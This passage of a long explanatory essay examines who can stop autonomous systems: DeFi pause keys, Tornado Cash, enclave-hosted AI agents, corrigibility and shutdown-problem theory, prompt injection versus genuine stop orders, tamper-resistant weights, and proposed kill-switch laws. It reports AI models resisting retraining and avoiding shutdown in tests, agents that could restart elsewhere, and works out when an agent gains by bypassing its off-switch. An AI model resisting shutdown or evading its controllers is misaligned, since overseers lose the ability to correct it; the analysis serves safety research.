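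In the current version, the guardian can also pause withdrawals, according to Compound's documentation. A pause could stop a thief from draining the deposits, but it also weakens the time lock, which protects users by giving them time to withdraw. Someone who controlled both the vote and the pause key could queue a hostile update and block withdrawals until it took effect.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 cases of theft and failure in cryptocurrency systems between 2016 and 2026. An emergency power could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and somebody used such a power in 130 cases. They examined 52 interventions closely. A small fixed group of keyholders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes and an appointed council in 60 to 90 minutes, while a general vote took days or weeks.

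In their model, the expected cost of an emergency power for a single type of attack is *C* + *p*(*TD* + *B*), where *C* is the cost of having the power at all, *p* the chance of an attack, *T* the time needed to contain it, *D* the damage per hour and *B* the disruption from the pause itself. Suppose an attack would drain $20 million an hour and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. Keyholders who stop it in 30 minutes limit the loss to $10 million, compared with $30 million for a council that takes 90 minutes. The faster arrangement saves an average of $1 million a year, so it is worth having only if it raises *C* by less than that.

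*C* is the hardest number to estimate. Elem and Talmon base it partly on how favorably people write about emergency powers online, which is weak evidence of how likely someone is to steal the key. *C* should also depend heavily on what the key can do. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) warns against treating a narrow pause role as equivalent to an unrestricted power to change the program.

Speed did not guarantee success. The keyholders contained 38 percent of their cases and the councils 54 percent, but the councils had only nine cases, which may have been easier. Some attacks finish within a single transaction, before anyone can react.

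The clearest evidence that a pause can work comes from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its developers had given each pool of money a pause switch that expired after a fixed period, so that eventually nobody could interfere. When attackers exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team limited the loss by pausing the newer pools, but could not stop the theft from older pools whose switches had expired.

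### Tornado Cash

The developers of Tornado Cash made its core contracts impossible to change. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a different wallet, so the public record doesn't link the two wallets. Mixers have lawful uses. Baker McKenzie's *Price of TORN Token Quintuples After Fifth Circuit Reverses Lower Court* (2024) mentions a user who wanted to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort.

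North Korean hackers also used it to launder stolen money. The US Treasury claimed that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, according to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*. In 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions that made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts, and six users sued.

A federal district court ruled for the Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit (2024), a US appeals court, reversed that ruling on November 26. The law lets the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership requires at least some control. Nobody could change the contracts any longer, including the people who wrote them, so nobody could own them and the Treasury could not block them.

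These contracts have no legitimate controller, so nobody could obey a court order to stop them. The ruling interprets the wording of one law, which Congress could change, and it does not protect contracts that their developers can still update. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) suggests that developers who keep the ability to update their contracts could face sanctions. If so, the ruling gives developers a legal reason to destroy their own means of stopping a program.

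The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The contracts kept running after his conviction.

The people who run a blockchain's computers can still intervene if enough of them agree. In 2016, after a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, most of Ethereum's operators adopted a new version of the record that reversed the theft. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could have added the ability with minor changes. But stopping one program this way is slow and disputed, and it makes every other program on the network look less permanent.

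### Secure enclaves

Smart contracts are a poor way to run a large AI model, because every computer in the network would have to repeat the calculations. Developers who want an AI agent that nobody can tamper with have turned to *secure enclaves*, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides a running program's memory even from the machine's owner.

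The processor can also prove which program is running. It computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can compute the hash of the published code and compare the two. If they match and the hardware is sound, the owner has not modified the program.

A password or wallet key that the program creates inside the enclave can therefore stay secret from everyone, including the developer. But the proof shows only which code is running, not whether it will behave well. An enclave would protect a program with a serious bug just as well.

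### AI agents with their own accounts

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an experiment with an AI agent called TEE_HEE, which had sole control of an account on the social network X and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its makers wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts. They gave the agent the passwords to an email account and the X account. It changed both passwords inside the enclave, removed any linked phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other session. It then posted every 30 minutes.

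Before launch, the makers set the program to reveal the passwords after seven days so that they could take the account back. Nobody had to send a command, but the timer worked only if the program was still running when the seven days ended.

For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents and studied ten recorded talks. The main reason people gave for building the agents was distrust of other people. One developer said that investors trusted an agent that held its own keys because no human could suddenly sell off its holdings. The group was small and recruited partly through personal referrals, so the study is better evidence of why enthusiasts build these agents than of how common the agents are.

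Hu and colleagues conclude that such agents have no kill switch by default. A developer can build one in, but then users have to trust whoever controls it, and the enclave was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The enclave also protects an agent that attackers have misled. In an experiment called Spore.fun, where agents issue their own tokens and can create new agents, people flooded one agent's social media feed until it misidentified a token as its own.

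Spore.fun's server automatically stops running an agent if the market value of the agent's token falls for two weeks. This needs no administrator, but it measures popularity rather than harm. A profitable fraud could keep running, and people who wanted to stop a harmless agent could try to push its token's price down.

### Who can still stop such an agent?

The enclave prevents the host from reading or changing the program, but the host can still cut the power. TEE_HEE's makers acknowledged that they could unplug the one machine it ran on.

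Cutting the power doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made or delete its posts. If the only copy of the wallet key was inside the enclave and the program never runs again, nobody can recover any money left in the wallet. If TEE_HEE's makers had unplugged it on the third day, they might have lost the passwords permanently, although X could still have suspended the account.

The host also can't be sure it has stopped the only copy. One developer told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down permanently and won't start again elsewhere. In *Decentralized Key Management*, a description of its own product, Oasis offers to spread control of an agent's keys across many computers so that there is no single point of failure. An agent built this way might recover its wallet on another machine after the first loses power.

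An agent with money can rent the machine it runs on. If it has $30,000 and computing costs $100 a day, it can run for 300 days without earning anything. Some companies that issue cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar can freeze them in specific wallets, as Tether did with $182 million in January 2026. A freeze could leave the agent unable to pay its host, but it wouldn't affect money held in ether, Ethereum's own currency.

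The company that supplies the AI model may have the most practical way to stop such an agent. TEE_HEE's accounts were inside the enclave, but it sent its questions to a model running elsewhere. Another developer told Hu and colleagues that most current agents would "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (access to outside services such as the model). An agent that runs a freely downloadable model on rented hardware would not have this weakness.

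Few agents are that independent so far. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents that use blockchains, found that most existing systems assist people or work within set limits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that owning a wallet does not make an agent independent, since its operators may still be able to shut down its servers. But Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that agents could soon pay for and extend their own operation.

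A less drastic design keeps the wallet key away from the agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes systems in which the agent sends each payment request to a separate signing service, which checks it against rules such as a spending limit before approving it. An owner who can change those rules can stop the agent's spending without finding the machine it runs on. Anyone who breaks into the owner's account could do the same, or raise the limit.

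## Language models that must resist hijackers and accept correction

A spending limit restrains an agent whether or not the agent cooperates. AI developers also want the model itself to cooperate when an authorized person stops or corrects it, and to refuse when a hijacker tries to change what it does.

Resisting hijackers conflicts with accepting correction. A criminal can easily corrupt a model that lets anyone change its aims, but a model that defends its aims may also resist a developer who has found a mistake in them. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* is a blog post about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted retraining. It discusses a common complaint from critics that safety researchers would raise the alarm whatever the result, because a model that resists could fight people and one that gives in could be turned to evil.

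The post favors correction because training leaves a model with a mix of aims that is reliable in situations like those it trained on and unpredictable elsewhere. Developers expect to find the bad aims by testing and then train them away. That could work even on a badly flawed model, but not on one that hides its flaws or pretends that the retraining has worked.

This is a good reason to give the developer access, but it doesn't help keep everyone else out. Ordinary security keeps many of them out. A company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) on its own servers can decide who retrains it. The dilemma is harder when a thief has copied the weights, when the developer has published them, or when an attacker can reach the model through the text it reads.

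### What a corrigible system would do

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

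The last two requirements involve a kind of hardening. A system that repairs its own shutdown button protects it against attackers as well as accidents. Holtman (2019), who defines corrigibility as not resisting changes by "authorized parties", found that agents of one corrigible design develop an incentive to protect the part of themselves that makes them correctable. Such an agent would resist a hacker who tried to remove its off-switch. But it would need a way to tell an authorized party from a hacker, and the definition doesn't provide one.

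### Why a shutdown button is hard to get right

Soares and colleagues studied an agent that maximizes a score. It gets its normal score if nobody presses its shutdown button, and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that if the reward is too low, the agent will give up some of its score to keep people from pressing the button, and if the reward is too high, it will do the same to get them to press it.

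Suppose an agent earns 10 points by running normally or *c* points by shutting down when told to. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press it, so the agent expects 5 + 0.5*c*. It could cut that chance to 10 percent by misleading its operators, but this would lower its normal score to 9. It would then expect 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is better than leaving the button alone whenever *c* is below 7.75. It could instead raise the chance to 90 percent by alarming its operators, which would also lower its normal score to 9. It would then expect 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is better than leaving the button alone whenever *c* is above 10.25.

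The agent therefore leaves the button alone only if *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation carries no penalty, the range shrinks to a single value, 10, at which the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues explored this kind of indifference but did not find a version that met all their requirements. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair its button after an attacker disables it.

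They also rejected penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still gains from deceiving its programmers will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They thought it unwise to build anything that searches for ways to harm its makers, even if the search would probably fail.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved similar results for a wider class of agents. An agent thinks the chance that people press its button is *g* if it leaves the button alone, a lower *f* if it tries to prevent them from pressing it, and a higher *h* if it tries to cause them to press it.

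The first theorem concludes that an agent that prefers the outcome in which it keeps running will reliably choose to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome in which it shuts down will reliably choose to cause one. It needs six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
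- It is indifferent between gambles that differ only in how they divide a chance between outcomes it likes equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.

This would matter little if the agent had no preference between running and shutting down. The second theorem suggests that a useful agent usually will have a preference, provided it can rank any two prospects as better, worse or exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent always prefers more facts when runs are the same length, each short run can tie with at most one long run. The agent can therefore be indifferent in at most six pairs and must have a preference in at least 30.

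The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the shutdown button later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, and gains nothing from a day on which it discovers nothing. It would then also give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from discovering those 101 tomorrow. An impatient agent would be safer, but it would also be less useful for any task that takes time.

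The theorems show designers which assumptions they would have to break. The third is the obvious candidate, since developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would give enough assurance, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, or its dislike might be too weak to deter it when tampering offered an unusually large benefit.

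### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that people greatly overestimate how much these results support the claim that a malfunctioning AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could switch it off. Thornley's agent decides whether it would like to be shut down, but in the dangerous case a person has asked the AI to stop. Thorstad illustrates the difference with a dog that would like to eat something nasty but drops it when told to.

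A shutdown request could change the agent's behavior in two ways. It is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so the agent might now expect a worse outcome from running than from stopping. And an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to defying the request, which violates Thornley's third assumption. Thornley argues that developers may fail to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad accepts this but thinks that sometimes failing to do what people want is far from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe.

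Thorstad raises a similar objection to the argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. An agent may have many goals, including some that a catastrophe would ruin, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them. Another theorem, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that training doesn't constrain what a model does in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

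Thorstad reports that some leading models avoided shutdown in tests, but that clearer instructions removed the behavior in follow-up work. According to Thorstad, researchers disagree about whether the behavior reveals a lasting tendency or mostly confusion about the instructions.

Thorstad's argument is persuasive when an agent receives a clear request from someone it has reason to trust, but weaker when the request could be forged. If attackers often send false stop requests, a well-meaning agent has good reason to discount stop requests, including genuine ones.

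Thorstad also warns that some remedies make agents worse at their tasks. Building on Thornley's work, Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins, while the retrained agent chooses between the two lengths at random. If the extra steps were worth a thousand coins, the retrained agent would still forgo them about half the time. It would presumably also have little reason to protect itself from an attacker's false stop command.

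### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what a human prefers but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, who knows *U*. It can act at once and bypass the off-switch, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

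The robot's incentive to wait is E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0), where E is the expected value and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can expect if it decides alone. If the human always decides correctly, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. This is because the human switches the robot off only when the action would do harm, and shutdown then serves the robot's own objective.

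This depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain of *U*, it can learn nothing by waiting, and any chance of a human mistake is a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then know too little about what people want to be of much use.

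Later versions of the game weaken the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot will not disable the switch if the human is fully rational, and that it will leave the switch alone with a less rational human only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the AI information that the human lacks. In optimal play, the AI then sometimes avoids shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less often.

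Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers make the AI uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose they tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and it is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will learn which drug works better, but will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

### What a forged signal does to the game

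In the original game, the signal always comes from the human. Now suppose an attacker may control the signal, and the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a well-informed human, who allows the good action and stops the bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it defers to an attacker, who stops the good action and allows the bad one, the expected value is −0.4 × 10 = −4. If the attacker controls the switch with probability *q*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 6 − 10*q*, which is better than acting alone only if *q* is below 0.4.

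At *q* = 0.5, a robot with entirely good intentions would do better to ignore its off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the same structure without an attacker. In their model, the human chooses the worse option with some probability, and whether the cause is confusion or malice makes no difference to the robot.

The threshold depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can forge a stop order but not block a real one can cause only false stops, while one who can block but not forge can cause only missed stops.

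| What the attacker can do | Value of deferring | Deferring beats acting if |
|---|---|---|
| Forge stop orders | 6 − 6*q* | *q* is below 2/3 |
| Block stop orders | 6 − 4*q* | *q* is below 1 |
| Both | 6 − 10*q* | *q* is below 0.4 |

If an attacker can only block stop orders, a robot that defers to its operators never does worse than one that acts alone, because no one can stop a robot that acts alone either.

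Authentication lowers *q* but may lock out the human. If an attacker controls the switch 30 percent of the time, deferring is worth 3. Suppose authentication cuts that to 2 percent, but 10 percent of the time the human cannot prove who they are and the robot switches itself off, which is worth 0. Deferring is now worth 0.88 × 6 − 0.02 × 4, or 5.2. Authentication is well worth having here, but it would not be if it locked the human out half the time.

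### When a stop order looks like an attack

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a web page, email or file, and a model that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

Developers train models to resist hijacking. In a typical example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains a line telling the model to forward the user's passwords. The training rewards the model for summarizing the email and penalizes it for forwarding anything. Other examples contain legitimate instructions from the user, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore all instructions. After many such examples, the model should obey or ignore an instruction according to where it appears.

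OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company gives every instruction an authority level, and that the model follows the higher-level instruction if two conflict. Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, text in files, web pages and the output of other programs has no authority by default.

Training agents to resist prompt injection is sensible, but that resistance also applies to stop orders. Suppose an agent is clearing out old files overnight, and an engineer notices it deleting the wrong ones. The engineer can't log in to the agent's console, so they leave a note in a file telling it to stop. The agent has been trained to expect attacks in files. The engineer is a legitimate controller, but the note looks just like one a prankster might have left. Better training against prompt injection would make the agent more likely to ignore it.

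The agent could require less evidence that an order is genuine when the order is to stop, because obeying a false stop order usually does less harm than obeying other false instructions. Let *r* be the probability that the order is genuine, *M* the harm from ignoring a genuine order and *F* the harm from an unnecessary pause. Pausing is better if *rM* > (1 − *r*)*F*, or equivalently if *r* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If ignoring a genuine order would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, the agent should pause even if the order has only a 1 percent chance of being genuine.

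But under a lenient rule, attackers who learn that a note saying "stop" works can leave one on every website they want agents to avoid, which lowers the share of stop orders that are genuine. It is often better for the agent to suspend only the steps it cannot undo, then ask for confirmation through a channel it trusts. In the engineer's case that channel was down, so the agent would wait until somebody repaired it, and a job that could have finished overnight might not.

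Operators can avoid some of this by ending the program that runs the agent, which doesn't require the model to accept an order. The model's judgment matters more when nobody can reach that program, or when the agent has already started work on other machines.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in projects it finds abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would. But if an appropriate authority wants to stop an action or pause Claude entirely, Claude should not resist by lying, sabotage or trying to copy itself elsewhere, though it may object openly.

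Anthropic also asks Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, and to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic. Claude can be less wary when such a message asks it to be more cautious, because it would usually follow that request even from an ordinary user. The same reasoning supports being less wary of a stop order that Claude can't verify.

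OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ruled out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals in themselves. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgment combined with faithfulness to "human intent and oversight". According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the new version adds an explicit principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the model.

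OpenAI handles legitimate authority mainly through a chain of command. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This settles most conflicts between honest people, but ranking sources by authority doesn't reveal when someone has taken over one of them. A thief with a developer's stolen password can write instructions with the developer's authority, and one who has stolen the weights can claim to be OpenAI.

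Anthropic wants Claude to stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorization. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, try to escape, or resist shutdown or retraining. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and called the old one solid. The main new criticism was that several principles already settle many of the added examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A stop order of doubtful origin is one such difficult case. Both documents describe what the companies want, and Thornley's doubts about whether a trained aversion is general and strong enough also apply to this training.

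### Why doing nothing may be safer than resisting

One reason to ask a model not to resist even people who have stolen it is that it could be wrong about the theft. Suppose hijackers control one session in 100,000, and the model recognizes 99 percent of real hijackings but also mistakes 0.1 percent of ordinary sessions for hijackings. In 100,000 sessions, it would raise an average of about 100 false alarms and one true alarm. A model that resisted shutdown after every alarm would resist its legitimate controllers about a hundred times as often as it resisted hijackers.

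An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately. If a model resisted shutdown whenever it believed its developer had lost control, an attacker could forge evidence of this, and the model would then help the attacker by resisting the developer. If the model became passive instead, the same forgery would only make it stop unnecessarily, and the developer could restart it.

The off-switch game supports passivity when the possible harm is large. Suppose the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, with the same probabilities as before. Acting alone is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100, or −34. Deferring is worth 6 − 46*q*, and switching off is still worth zero. The robot should defer if *q* is below about 0.13 and switch itself off if *q* is higher. Acting alone is never the best choice, however unreliable the signal becomes. When the bad outcome was −10, the robot should have bypassed its switch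 once *q* rose above 0.4.

A rule against all resistance is also easier to enforce, because investigators can treat any attempt by a model to copy itself to another server as a fault. If the developer's policy allowed resistance in some circumstances, they would first have to work out whether the model had a permitted reason.

Passivity has drawbacks. A hijacker can easily stop a passive model, and passivity works badly when there is no safe state to stop in, such as partway through switching a hospital to backup power. It also gives little protection against a thief who has the weights, since a model that refuses to help the thief still won't resist being retrained to help. The developer therefore has to rely on keeping the weights secure.

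### Open models that resist retraining

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. Users can adapt a model to their language or business, but they can also remove its safeguards with a modest amount of further training. Researchers have therefore tried to make the weights themselves tamper-resistant, so that harmful retraining is harder.

One method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks work poorly. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere published a version in 2024, but a group led from Princeton soon showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat it. An attacker who has the weights can keep trying different settings in private, so a defense has to withstand attacks that its designers never tested.

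In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about such threats. But they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the conversation, for example through a search tool.

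SEAM, another 2025 method, links a model's useful abilities to its safeguards, so that retraining it on harmful material also ruins its performance on ordinary tasks. The method resembles the locks that disable a nuclear weapon after too many wrong codes.

Whether these methods obstruct legitimate correction depends on how narrowly they work. Filtering out one subject shouldn't prevent a developer from fixing a model's politeness, arithmetic or response to stop orders. A method that made all retraining difficult would preserve mistakes along with safeguards. SEAM is probably somewhere in between. It is meant to leave harmless retraining unaffected, but a safety team that retrains a model on harmful examples, perhaps to teach it to recognize them, might trigger the same collapse as an attacker would.

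Unlike the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a file of weights has no key switch. Anyone who holds the file can try to change it, and the defense responds to what the new training teaches, regardless of who is doing it. A vaccine laboratory with a good reason to restore the missing biology knowledge would meet the same resistance as a terrorist. The original developer could go back to an earlier copy or train again on the unfiltered data, but the laboratory usually has only the published file. The developer also cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded, because their owners decide whether to install a new version.

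## Proposals to require off-switches in AI models and chips

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can stop the model by refusing to run it. Lawmakers in several countries have proposed requiring developers to keep this ability, and some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown. Critics say a switch that could stop a system used by millions of people would attract the attackers that security measures are meant to keep out.

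### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. A company would have to comply if it offered such a system as an online service and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

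Each company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, would write the detailed rules and would have to consider including milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving the work could help a hospital or grid operator that cannot safely do without the system.

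The secretary could order any of the required stops after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- Somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
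- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad. An agent that obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in an email might qualify, even if it did little harm. However, the bill requires the secretary's response to be proportionate.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A mistaken order could keep a system offline for a week before the company got any answer from the secretary.

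The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, for example by ignoring an order. $20 million is about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The largest companies might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply while they contested an order. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order would probably worry these companies more than the fine.

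Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

### No duty to secure the switch

The bill does not require companies to protect the shutdown mechanism from attackers or to check that a stop order is genuine. The secretary could add such requirements by rule. CISA would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these would be due 90 days after the first mandatory rules.

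The missing authentication is less of a risk because the order would go to people at the company, who would operate the switch themselves. Someone who forged an order would have to deceive staff who could telephone the department to check. But the staff would have to act "as soon as practicable" and would face large fines for delay, so they might obey first and check later. An agreed procedure for calling back would take little effort.

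An attacker who broke into the company could use the switch directly, without forging an order, or disable it so that a genuine order had no effect. Under the bill, interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction is grounds for an order, but a second order would also have no effect while the switch was disabled.

The bill also does not explicitly require companies to test the switch in advance. CISA would verify that a company had obeyed an order only after the company reported doing so. Cloudflare's engineers discovered the fault in their kill switch only by using it. Under the bill, a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery does not count as a violation, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software bug might owe no penalty.

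### The European stop button

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be both stoppable and resistant to attack. These include systems that employers use to choose staff and that utilities use to help run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, and allows developers to make it robust through redundancy, including backups.

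Article 15 should also protect the stop function, since it is part of the system, which is an advantage over the American bill. But neither article gives stopping priority over security measures that get in the way, whereas the industrial standard IEC 62443 does so for emergency actions in a plant. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, objects that such provisions rarely specify who may stop a system, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

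The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. If the postponement has taken effect, Articles 14 and 15 do not yet bind anyone.

The articles also do not cover a general-purpose model merely because it is powerful. Separate rules require developers of the most capable models to secure them and let the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop it from running elsewhere.

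### California's recommendations

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. Two years later he asked for advice on a similar requirement. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, required a state agency to assess a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organization continually checking that it works. The order cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months.

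The agency's recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself. Companies would also have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The federal bill allows 15 days, so officials could go that long without knowing about a system they might need to stop.

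Outside inspections would address the federal bill's lack of advance testing, provided the inspectors are independent of the companies. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The recommendations suggest that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. Attackers would also have more people to target if inspectors could operate a switch or knew exactly how it worked.

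None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to enact "real shutdown authority". The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for the independent organizations, so regular checks of a kill switch are unlikely to begin before then.

### Why Britain refused

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on September 11. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) describes the proposal as a "last-resort power" for the state.

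The Cabinet Office argued that blocking a model in Britain would not keep anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The office did not argue that attackers might misuse the power to block models. The BBC added that the proposal could still go through Parliament but was unlikely to become law without the government's support.

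The government is right that it cannot stop a model running in Virginia. Its argument is weaker for a model running in a British data center, or for an agent connected to a British bank's payment system. Stopping either could limit the damage in Britain even if other copies kept running abroad.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since disagreed with the government. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. The committee accepts that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction.

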